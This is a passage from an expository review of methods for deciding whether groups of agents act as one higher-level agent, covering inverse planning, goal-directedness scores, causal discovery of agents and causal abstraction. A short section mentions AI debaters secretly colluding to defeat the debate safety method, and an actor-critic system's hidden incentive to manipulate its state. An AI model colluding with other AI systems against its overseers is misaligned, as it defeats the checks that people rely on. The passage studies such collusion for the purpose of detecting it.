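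A more ambitious alternative to the single planner gives each member its own cost function and assumes that the members respond to one another. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) takes this approach. It looks for the unknown weights in each agent's cost function that make an expert's recorded trajectory most probable, provided that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

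Such a comparison can favour separate planners. In the game of opera and football, suppose both people play the equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In nine typical evenings, they go to their separate favourites four times, meet at the opera twice, meet at the football twice, and go to each other's favourites once. These nine evenings are about 825 times more probable under the equilibrium than under a single planner who wants the two together, has no preference between the venues and fails one time in ten.

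But if the observer allows the planner a failure rate of 50%, the ratio falls to about 2.8. A planner who fails that often is choosing at random, so the lower ratio does little to support the single-planner model. Still, an observer should report how much error each model allows, because that choice may largely account for a ratio of 825.

Separate planners are also harder to model. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice racing for cheese, one mouse might see the other move away from the cheese. She has to decide whether her rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may have anticipated this. An observer who models such reasoning has to choose how many levels of it to include, and different choices can lead to different predictions.

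### Teams in a stag hunt

With three agents, an observer has to work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, developed a form of inverse planning for this problem. They build explanations from three operations:

- **Joint planning** treats several agents as one hypothetical team-agent that controls all of them and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each member works out the team's plan and plays its own part.
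- **Best response** finds the plan that maximises a single agent's reward.
- **Replacement** fixes the policies of some agents and treats them as part of the environment, which leaves a game with fewer players.

These operations can be combined. Suppose hunter A believes that B and C are working together against it. The observer first replaces A with a naive version that, for example, moves at random, and finds B and C's joint plan against that version. The observer then returns to the original game, replaces B and C with hunters who follow that plan, and finds A's best response. Shum and colleagues call the resulting structures *composable team hierarchies*. They apply Bayes' rule to these hierarchies as the observer in the corridor applied it to the charger and the shelf.

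They tested the method on nine scenes in which three hunters moved around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hare stays still, and any hunter can catch it alone for 1 point. A stag runs from nearby hunters, and at least two must enter its square at the same time to catch it and split 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything, so a hunter who catches a hare ends the others' chance of a stag.

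Thirty-seven people in the United States watched the scenes a few moves at a time. At three points in each scene, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. This gave 81 average ratings to compare with the model's probabilities.

The model's inferences generally matched people's judgments about whether all three hunters, two of them or none were working together, often after a single move. The inferences also changed when people's judgments did. In one scene, B and C seemed about to corner a stag until C turned aside for a hare, and both the model's inferences and the observers' judgments quickly shifted away from B and C being a team.

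In one scene, people were quicker than the model to see B and C as a team, and the model came closer to their ratings when the researchers raised its prior probability of cooperation. In general, people were less confident than the model and changed their ratings more slowly. The model matched people's ratings better when it averaged over all the hierarchies, weighted by their probabilities, than when it used only the most probable one.

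In a second experiment with the same scenes, people predicted each hunter's next move. Their predictions correlated with the model's at above 0.7. A model in which hunters reason about one another but never plan as a team did worse. Including something like a higher-level agent therefore helps a model predict what people expect.

This is good evidence about how people interpret groups, but weaker evidence about whether the groups have a shared plan. Two hunters who catch a stag get 10 points each, compared with 1 for a hare, so a selfish hunter who expects a companion to go for the stag should go too. Shum and colleagues considered only hierarchies one level deep, which seem to leave out a selfish hunter who expects the others to plan a stag hunt. If so, moves that self-interest explains equally well would count as evidence for a team.

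Hunters in the scenes also earned rewards for converging on the same square, so a simple rule about who is approaching whom might do nearly as well as the model. Shum and colleagues suggest testing the model in settings where agents can open doors for one another or physically block them.

Scale is another problem. Each hunter has five possible moves, including staying put, so three hunters have 125 joint actions in each round. Ten would have almost 10 million, not counting the ways to divide them into teams. For large groups, Shum and colleagues suggest using coarser methods that ignore individual mental states, or using visible signs of membership, such as clothing or language, to rule out most of the possible teams. They warn that such signs could introduce biases.

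### When contact and shape matter

Later work studies agents that push and obstruct one another. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) infers agents' goals and relationships from their movements, and compares two ways of describing those movements. The coarser one reduces a scene to facts such as whether one thing is touching, attached to or close to another. This description works when two agents go to different objects and do not interact.

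A method that relies on descriptions such as "both agents are touching the box" struggles to tell whether they are pushing it together or in opposite directions, because the description is true in both cases. It also can't tell whether an agent is strong enough to move the box. Inverse planning with a more realistic model of the physics identified goals more accurately. An investigator of AI agents might face a similar problem with a log that records only that two agents edited the same file, since one could have been undoing the other's work.

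All these methods start with a list of the agents. In his undergraduate thesis, *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, Muppidi (2025) instead tries to find the agents in raw video. His model splits a scene into entities and looks for hidden actions that explain how each one changes. It treats an entity as an agent if its movements seem to follow a policy of its own, rather than just the dynamics of its surroundings.

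In three video-game settings, the model learned representations that predicted agents' actions and goals better than those of rival methods. When an obstacle was removed, it correctly predicted that an agent would take the direct route. But the agents it finds are individual entities, even in a game where two of them cooperate. Finding a higher-level agent this way would mean looking for hidden joint actions that explain the behaviour of several entities at once.

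### How people see groups of moving shapes

People readily see goals in very simple movements. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), who showed people an animation of geometric shapes. Viewers spoke of the shapes as living beings instead of describing them physically. For example, they saw a fight if one triangle vibrated near another.

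Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres found in *The perceived intentionality of groups* (1999) that people also ascribe intentions to groups of shapes that move together. The shapes have no beliefs and make no plans, so any intention that viewers see in the group comes from its pattern of movement. People can therefore have a vivid impression that a group has a purpose even when none of its members is planning anything.

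People also seem to treat group minds and individual minds as alternatives. In experiments on companies and other collectives, *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* found that the more mind people ascribed to a group, the less they ascribed to its members. Inverse planning does not require this trade-off. A chess club may play for the championship while each of its players plays to win her own game, and an observer may need both facts to predict a surprising draw offer. A model that closely fits human judgements could reproduce the trade-off.

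### Is the group an agent or a device?

Inverse planning assumes that a system has a goal and finds the most probable one. Orseau and colleagues drop this assumption in *Agents and Devices* by comparing two kinds of explanation for the system's behaviour. The system may be an agent, which has a goal and usually picks actions that serve it, or a device, which has a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half.

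Each kind of explanation covers many possible systems, so the observer averages over them, which penalises flexible explanations. A large family of rules can fit almost any behaviour, but it spreads its probability over all of those behaviours, leaving little for any one of them. If a single goal predicts the same behaviour, the observer favours the agent explanation.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal. A device chose its move from what was in front of it and the direction it had last moved, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. The likelihoods gave these results:

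| Behaviour | Better explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | Device | About 300 million |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The long detour is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have produced a path to it. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. A model that allowed agents to switch goals outperformed the device model by a factor of more than 10¹⁴, but the device model outperformed a fixed-goal model by a factor of about a trillion. A group's goal may also change as its members gain and lose influence, and an observer who assumes that the goal is fixed may wrongly conclude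 that the group has none.

To apply the method to the two robots, the observer could treat them as a single system whose output is both robots' choices of site. In the agent model, the pair wants both sites covered but fails at an unknown rate, and the observer averages over all rates from 0% to 100%. In the device model, the pair has a fixed habit, with an unknown probability for each of the four joint actions, and the observer averages over every possible set of these probabilities.

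If the ten rounds contain five of one covering arrangement, four of the other and one failure, the agent model makes the record about 3.2 times more probable. That raises the probability that the pair is an agent from 50% to 76%. After 100 rounds split 45, 45, 5 and 5, the ratio is still only about 36. A goal easily predicts the record better than coin tosses do, but a habit with the right probabilities soon predicts it almost as well as a goal.

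The result depends on which devices the observer allows. If the observer allows every possible computer program and treats shorter programs as more probable, some of these programs contain a planner. A device can then imitate any agent by including that planner, which lengthens its program by only a fixed amount, so the evidence for agency can never grow beyond a certain point. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

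Both of their explanations treat the pair as one system, so they assume that the observer has already identified that system. Identifying it is much of the problem for groups. To test whether the pair is two agents instead, the observer would need a third kind of explanation, in which each robot has its own goal and error rate. The leader with a follower is an explanation of this kind, and it would again tie with the single planner.

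### Measuring how goal-directed a pair is

Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, an observer can ask how well a particular goal predicts what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this, the one that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise with their mouse and black hole. For every level of success that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the system's competence. In simple cases, these policies have the same exponential form as the rule for the robot in the corridor, with β as the level of competence. The score is:

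score = highest value over β of the average of [ln P(action | goal, β) − ln(1/number of actions)]

In the paper's example, a mouse must go left or right to reach some cheese and chooses the correct direction 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also chooses correctly 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

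The score doesn't change if the observer multiplies all the utilities by the same number, and it is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. Easy goals also produce low scores, because success is poor evidence that the system was pursuing the goal when almost any behaviour would succeed. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target region on a grid with a cliff, the best policy's score for reaching it fell.

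The same calculation works for the two robots if the observer treats their joint action as one decision with four options. The model that best fits the goal of covering both sites gives the same probabilities as before, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and scores 0.37. Perfect coverage would score 0.69. The score of 0.37 is also the average log-likelihood ratio per round, so ten rounds give a ratio of e^3.68, or about 40, as in the comparison with coin tosses.

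Scoring the robots separately gives a different result. If robot 1 leads, it chooses at random and scores 0. Robot 2 sees the choice and takes the other site 90% of the time, so it scores 0.37 and accounts for all of the pair's goal-directedness. With a central planner, there is only one decision to score, and it also scores 0.37. To know which calculation is right, the observer has to know what information goes into each decision, and can't learn that from a list of joint actions.

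A high joint score doesn't show that a group is acting together either. Suppose robot 1 never leaves A and robot 2 never leaves B, and neither knows the other exists. The pair scores 1.39, the highest value possible with four options, for a utility function that rewards exactly this arrangement. But each robot scores 0.69 for staying where it is, and these individual scores already add up to 1.39.

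The joint score is therefore most useful when compared with the members' own scores. In the original example, each robot goes to A half the time, so it scores 0 if the observer ignores what that robot can see of the other. The pair's whole score of 0.37 is then in excess of the members' scores. In this example, the excess equals the mutual information between the robots' choices, which is how much knowing one choice reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0.37 nats, or about 0.53 bits.

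MacDermott and colleagues point out several limits. In general, computing the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, which is easy for a simulated team but hard for agents trading in a real market. A record of past behaviour is not enough. The calculation may also become intractable in complex environments, and joint decisions make the number of options grow very quickly. A low score may mean only that the observer didn't measure the outcomes the group cares about.

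The score also does not distinguish reliable failure from success. Two robots that always went to the same site would score 0.69 for the goal of covering both sites, because an observer could predict their behaviour perfectly by assuming that they are trying to avoid that goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such systems a negative score.

Even then, a system's goal may not show in its behaviour if the system is bad at pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do, then how much of that ability it uses on a given task. For a group, the first step would have to measure what the members can do together as well as what each can do alone.

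### Different goals that fit the same behaviour

Even an unlimited record of an agent's behaviour is usually consistent with several goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function assigns points to what happens at each step. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a classical result that behaviour does not generally determine this function. In the extreme case, a constant utility function fits any behaviour, even a rock's, but many informative functions are also impossible to tell apart by behaviour.

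Suppose one delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel it delivers. A second robot gets the same, but also gains 3 points whenever it enters the hall and loses 3 whenever it leaves. If every trip starts and ends outside the hall, the extra points cancel and the two robots choose the same routes. An observer who concluded that the second robot liked the hall would be right about its rewards but would learn nothing useful about those trips.

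Strength of preference is just as hard to identify. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish a group with strong preferences that chooses carelessly from one with weaker preferences that chooses more carefully.

An observer may also be unable to tell whether a group wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for that intermediate result as for the outcome. For example, if covering both sites matters only because it keeps a customer happy, the robots will look at least as committed to covering the sites as to pleasing the customer. This makes goals easier to detect, because the observer doesn't have to wait for distant consequences, but it also makes it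 easy to mistake a means for an end.

With groups, we must also work out whose goal explains the behaviour. The robots' record fits a pair that wants both sites covered. It fits equally well if robot 1 has no preferences and robot 2 prefers to be alone, in which case the only goal is robot 2's.

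## Causal tests that intervene on the members

A record of where the two robots went, however long, cannot show whether a planner, a leader or a beacon coordinates them. An observer has a better chance of finding out through an *intervention*, which means changing one part of a system from outside to see how the rest responds. For example, the observer could hold one robot at site B and watch where the other goes.

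### Agents adapt when their actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency in terms of interventions. On this definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

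They argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system does and not what it would have done in other circumstances. They also doubt that the comparison works for very simple choices. If a system only ever goes left or right, the description of its behaviour is already so short that referring to a goal can't shorten it.

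This definition also excludes thermostats, since they don't adapt to being wired backwards. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the wiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with rewards. The finished policy usually doesn't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

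Language models are harder to classify. A model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, but it can read that a rule has changed and act accordingly. It has then changed its policy if "policy" means how it is handling the current task, but not if the word means its whole rule for turning text into actions.

### How the discovery algorithm works

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 30%.

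The model's three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. If an observer starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that learns of this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

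The test works only if the mouse can learn about the change. If the observer moves the cheese in a single round without warning, even a clever mouse will go right as usual. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which agents can take into account when they choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which happen after that choice.

The algorithm has four steps:

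1. Take two variables, counting mechanisms as variables. Hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does for any setting of the rest, draw an arrow from the one to the other. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, run two further experiments. In one, stop the variable at the start of the arrow from affecting anything else. In the other, do the same to the variable at the end. Mark the arrow if the response survives the first experiment and disappears in the second.
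3. Wherever there is a marked arrow, label the variable at its end a decision and the variable at its start a utility, meaning something that an agent wants for its own sake.
4. Assign all the decisions and utilities that marked arrows connect to the same agent.

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but only the arrow from the cheese gets a mark. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice, so its position is only a means to an end. This distinction is an advantage over MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness, in which a means can score at least as high as the end it serves.

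Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the right agents under five assumptions:

- After any change to the mechanisms, the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium, both in the whole game and in every part of it that is a game in its own right.
- No agent switches between equally good policies without a reason.
- Only decisions respond in the way that step 2 tests for.
- The observer can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.
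- Each connected set of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent.

The last assumption causes trouble for groups. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both want those preferences satisfied. Because they share a utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope that later work will separate agents with the same utility. Someone looking for higher-level agents might welcome the result, but the algorithm would merge the pair even if they coordinated badly.

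### Holding one robot still

Suppose the observer holds robot 2 at site B for many rounds. If a planner knows this and wants both sites covered, it will send robot 1 to A every time, and robot 1 will get there in about 90% of rounds if orders fail as often as before. If robot 1 is instead a leader that chooses at random, it will still go to A half the time. The observer can then release robot 2 and hold robot 1 at A.

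| Arrangement | Robot 1 goes to A while robot 2 stays at B | Robot 2 goes to B while robot 1 stays at A |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows about the change | About 90% | About 90% |
| Robot 1 leads at random, robot 2 follows | 50% | 90% |
| Both robots read a beacon | 50% | 50% |

The three arrangements fit the passive record equally well, but they now lead to different predictions. If robot 1 goes to A in nine out of ten rounds while robot 2 stays at B, that result is about 40 times more probable with a planner than with a random leader or a beacon.

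However, a result of 50% wouldn't rule out a planner, because a planner that didn't know robot 2 was stuck would still send robot 1 to each site half the time. So the observer has to tell the planner that robot 2 is stuck or give it time to notice.

A result of 90% wouldn't prove there is a planner either. If robot 1 had the goal of covering both sites and could see that robot 2 wasn't moving, it would go to A without any orders. Two robots that watched each other would produce the same numbers as a planner in both columns. The experiment shows that each robot's behaviour adapts to the other's position, but not where the decision is made.

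The observer can test what the pair wants by changing the effects of its actions. Suppose the observer reverses robot 2's steering, so that choosing A takes it to B and choosing B takes it to A. A pair that wants both sites covered will learn to choose the same site for both robots, while a pair with a fixed habit of choosing different sites will send both robots to the same site.

If the robots cover both sites in nine of the next ten rounds, that result is 9⁸ (about 43 million) times more probable if the pair has adapted than if it has kept its habit. In the passive record, 100 rounds favoured the goal over the habit by a factor of only about 36. But a follower that learned to steer backwards could pass this test without its leader's help, so the observer needs both experiments.

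### When one agent can stand in for several

Each of these experiments tests one thing about the pair. Jørgensen and colleagues set a broader standard by requiring a model of the group as one agent to correctly predict the results of a range of interventions. They use *causal abstraction*, in which a simpler causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a more detailed one. For example, a model of a gas's temperature and pressure can predict the effect of heating the gas without representing each molecule.

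The first step is to define an agent within a causal model. A *rationality relation* lists the policies that an agent with a particular utility function might choose in each context, where the context includes the policies of all the other agents. The best-response relation lists only best responses, while a looser relation could also allow policies that come close. A member counts as an agent if its actual policy is on the list in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if its response to the same observations also differs between at least two contexts.

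Unlike Kenton and colleagues, who treat utilities as separate variables in the causal model, they treat a utility function as a calculation from variables already in the model. For example, one agent might want as many bicycles in the world as possible and another as few as possible. Nobody could change how satisfied one is with the number of bicycles without also affecting the other, so giving their utilities separate variables would be misleading.

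Three things connect the detailed model of the members to the simpler model of the group:

- The *alignment of variables* says which detailed variables each simpler one stands for. The two robots' choices might become one joint choice. No detailed variable can belong to two simpler ones, but the simpler model can leave some out.
- The *value mappings*, written τ, translate the values of these variables. For example, "robot 1 at A, robot 2 at B" might become "both sites covered".
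- The *intervention mappings*, written ω, translate changes to mechanisms. Reversing robot 2's steering becomes a change in how the pair's joint choice affects which sites it covers.

The simpler model is an abstraction if it satisfies this equation for every change y that ω can translate:

P[S(M; y)](τ(V)) = P[S(M\*; ω(y))](V\*)

Here M is the detailed model, with variables V, and M\* is the simpler model, with variables V\*. S stands for the solutions, the combinations of policies that are consistent with one another after the change, such as Nash equilibria. On the left-hand side, we change the members' situation, let them reach an equilibrium and translate the outcome into the group's terms. On the right-hand side, we translate the change first and then let the single agent respond. Both sides must give the same probabilities. If there are several equilibria, both models must give the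 same set of probability distributions.

The equation must also hold when nobody changes anything, so the simpler model has to match ordinary behaviour. In a *strong* abstraction, every change to the simpler model also corresponds to at least one possible change to the detailed model.

If the simpler model treats both robots' choices as a single joint choice, it has no way to fix only robot 2's choice, so the equation doesn't cover that change. It does cover jamming robot 2's wheels at B, since that changes what the joint choice achieves. The abstraction therefore tests how the group responds to its surroundings, but not whether the members would stay coordinated if someone took control of one of them.

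### The actor and the critic

The clearest positive example is a common design in reinforcement learning with two parts, an *actor* and a *critic*. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for its action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer this prediction is to the actual reward. Together they appear to maximise the actual reward, although this is not the utility of either part.

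Suppose an actor chooses between two actions, each of which leads to state 0 or state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 20%, and action 1 does so with probability 90%. A reward follows 10% of the time in state 0 and 80% of the time in state 1. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 for action 0 and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an observer swaps the rewards in the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0.

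A single agent maximising the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for all values of these probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the actor and the critic. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the single-agent model but did not prove it valid. Their own algorithm finds two agents in the detailed model. If the observer holds the critic's policy fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in the states, because it only follows the critic's predictions.

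This matters for predicting what the system will try to influence. The standard method for reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram was designed for one agent at a time. When Jørgensen and colleagues apply it here, the result suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to manipulate the state. The single agent in the simpler model does have this incentive, because the state determines its reward, so an investigator who checked the actor and the critic separately would miss it.

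The proof relies on a critic that makes accurate predictions for both actions, but the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. In the original example, the critic could correctly predict 0.24 for action 0 but wrongly predict 0.1 for action 1. The actor would then always take action 0, and neither would have any reason to change, but a single agent would take action 1. In practice, actors often try other actions during training, which gives the critic a reason to correct such errors.

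### Members who want the same thing

Two agents can have the same utility function without forming a higher-level agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two members each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the number of points in the table.

| | Member 2 chooses 0 | Member 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent that controlled both choices would choose 1 for both and get 2 points. Two separate members might do the same, but they might also both choose 0, since switching alone would then reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The detailed model has two equilibria and the single-agent model has one, so the equation fails.

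The result changes under what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first-mover rationality*, where each member chooses as if the other would see its choice and respond to it. Each expects 1 point from choosing 0 and 2 points from choosing 1, so both choose 1. The single-agent model is then a strong abstraction. This requires each member to have accurate beliefs about which others are agents and what they want.

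An observer could test whether a pair is run by a single planner or consists of two members who only respond to each other's current choices. Suppose both members have been choosing 1 and earning 2 points, and the observer raises the payoff for two zeros from 1 to 3. A planner would switch both choices to 0. Two separate members would keep choosing 1, because whoever switched first would get nothing. If one member could announce its choice first, they would switch to 0 as well, and the observer could no longer distinguish them from a planner.

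This example also shows the risk of merging agents just because they share a utility, as Kenton and colleagues' algorithm does. If the pair settles on two zeros, treating them as one agent predicts the wrong choice for both members.

### Ruling out a higher-level agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent. Their Proposition 16 applies if the simpler model is a strong abstraction and two other conditions hold:

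- Every member of the group keeps the same policy, whatever changes in the rest of the system.
- The simpler model preserves every distinction in what the group can observe before it acts.

To see why, take any two contexts in the simpler model. Because the abstraction is strong, each can be produced by some change to the detailed model. The members keep the same policies, so they respond to any observation with the same probabilities in both contexts. The simpler model preserves all differences between observations, so translating the behaviour into that model can't introduce a difference. By the consistency equation, the group's behaviour in the simpler model is therefore the same in both contexts. Since this holds for any two contexts, the group never adapts.

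The condition about observations is easy to overlook. Suppose a robot always goes to A when a light is red and to B when it is green, but the simpler model records only that the light is on. If someone increases the share of rounds with a red light from 50% to 90%, the share in which the robot goes to A will also rise from 50% to 90%. In the simpler model, the robot seems to have changed its response to the same observation, although it still follows the same rule.

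In *debate*, a safety method, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters secretly worked together, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule this out.

The proposition is hard to use with language models, though. If a language model's policy is its whole rule for turning text into actions, the policy stays fixed as long as the weights do. A team of language models could then never count as a non-trivial agent in a simpler model that preserved everything the members read, however flexibly the team behaved. But any useful summary of thousands of messages will lose some distinctions, so the proposition won't apply to it.

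### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their approach in a simulation of 1,000 citizens divided among five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is:

aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is pollution by the citizen's own country and Q is total pollution by all five countries. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, but the benefit eventually falls, and they suffer from total pollution. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens. The interventions reduce a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

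In the detailed model, pollution levels come from an equilibrium among all the citizens. In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, AQ-style terms replaced by its own three parameters A, B and D. Maximising this utility gives:

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

The researchers estimated δ for each country from experiments that changed only the preferences of citizens elsewhere. They then trained a neural network to turn changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences into values of α for the five countries. This network is the intervention mapping ω. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others, under three voting rules:

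- In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) vote, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make it worthwhile to report honestly.
- In a median vote, the country adopts the median of the levels that its citizens vote for.
- Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country.

The table gives the average absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. For the third rule, it averages these levels over the possible dictators.

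| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was certain to be good because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of the same form, so each country maximises the kind of utility that the simpler model assumes. The remaining error comes from estimating the model, so the result mainly shows that the estimation works.

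The median vote is a more interesting case, because no such calculation guarantees that a country will behave like one agent. But the baseline ignores the intervention, so almost any model that learned how pollution responds to citizens' preferences would beat it. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, would be a better comparison.

Such a network might do just as well. Rearranging the equation gives α = 2(q + δQ), so for any five pollution levels there are five values of α that produce them exactly. If δ is 0.4, for example, a country that pollutes 1.5 units out of a world total of 8 has an α of 9.4. Since the network can output any values of α, it can fit pollution levels even if they don't result from countries pursuing goals.

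A stricter test would change only the preferences of citizens abroad and check whether a country's α stayed the same. If the country is an agent with a stable goal, foreigners' preferences should affect its choice only through how much their countries pollute. The network received information about all 1,000 citizens, so nothing ensured that this restriction held.

The poor result for the random dictator is evidence against a goal that lasts from one draw to the next, but it doesn't show that the country lacks a goal after each draw. Once the draw has taken place, the country acts exactly as one agent, the dictator. The network has no information about who won the draw, so it can't predict that person's preferences.

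The researchers also specified in advance which citizens belonged to which country. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realistic assumptions.

### Limits in practice

Both methods assume that agents have finished adapting, but agents that learn at the same time may never do so. In rock, paper, scissors, one player might learn to play paper against rock, the other might respond by learning scissors, and the first might then switch to rock. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that models based on equilibria don't capture such cycles. For complicated systems, they suggest treating a few complete policies as the options in a smaller game, which would be easier to analyse.

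The results also depend on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the utility. It labels the thermometer a decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if the readings are left out. Each of these labellings is reasonable for the model used.

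A commenter on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* asked how to tell policies from other variables in real systems, and whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A team member replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in another world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. Another reply on the team's behalf expected that simplifying a model would usually preserve whether it contained any agents, but not how many, which is the question when inferring higher-level agents.

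The number of comparisons needed is another obstacle. With 20 variables, there are 380 ordered pairs to test. Even if each variable had only two possible values, the other 18 could take 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of values for each pair. Showing that no variable affects any other would therefore take about 100 million comparisons. Assumptions about the system can greatly reduce this number, but the investigator then has to justify them.

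Tom Everitt, who worked on the method, said in the same discussion that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thinks the work is mainly valuable for making arguments about agency precise, because it describes an experiment that someone could run in principle.

*The Science of Agent Networks*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticises existing definitions of collective agency on similar grounds. It says that several, including the one by Jørgensen and colleagues, either need infeasibly many observations and interventions or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply in practice. Lewis Hammond, one of those colleagues, works at the foundation. The foundation wants to fund definitions that researchers can test in realistic settings.

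AI agents are easier to experiment on than countries or firms. An investigator can copy a team, restart it from the same point and change only one member's instructions. But Jørgensen and colleagues published their framework only in April 2026, and no published study seems to have applied it yet to a working team of language models.

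## Statistical measures of joint information and of boundaries

An investigator who can't experiment on a group, or can't run the millions of comparisons in a full causal search, may still have a record of what the members did. The investigator can apply statistical measures to this record, some to estimate how closely the members' behaviour is connected and others to look for the boundary between the group and its surroundings. Neither kind requires proposing a goal first, so a high score may have nothing to do with goals.

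### What one robot's choice reveals about the other's

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The *mutual information* between two variables is the amount by which their separate entropies exceed the entropy of the pair:

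I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Each of the two robots goes to site A half the time, so each robot's choice has an entropy of 1 bit. The four joint actions have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so the pair has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.47, or about 0.53 bits. If the robots chose independently, the pair would have an entropy of 2 bits and the mutual information would be 0.

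The figure is 0.53 bits whether a planner, a leader or a beacon coordinates the robots, because all three produce the same four probabilities. Recording the beacon's colour changes the picture. Once an observer knows the colour, one robot's choice reveals almost nothing more about the other's, and the mutual information falls to about 0.004 bits. (It isn't exactly 0 because the robots never misread the colour in the same round.)

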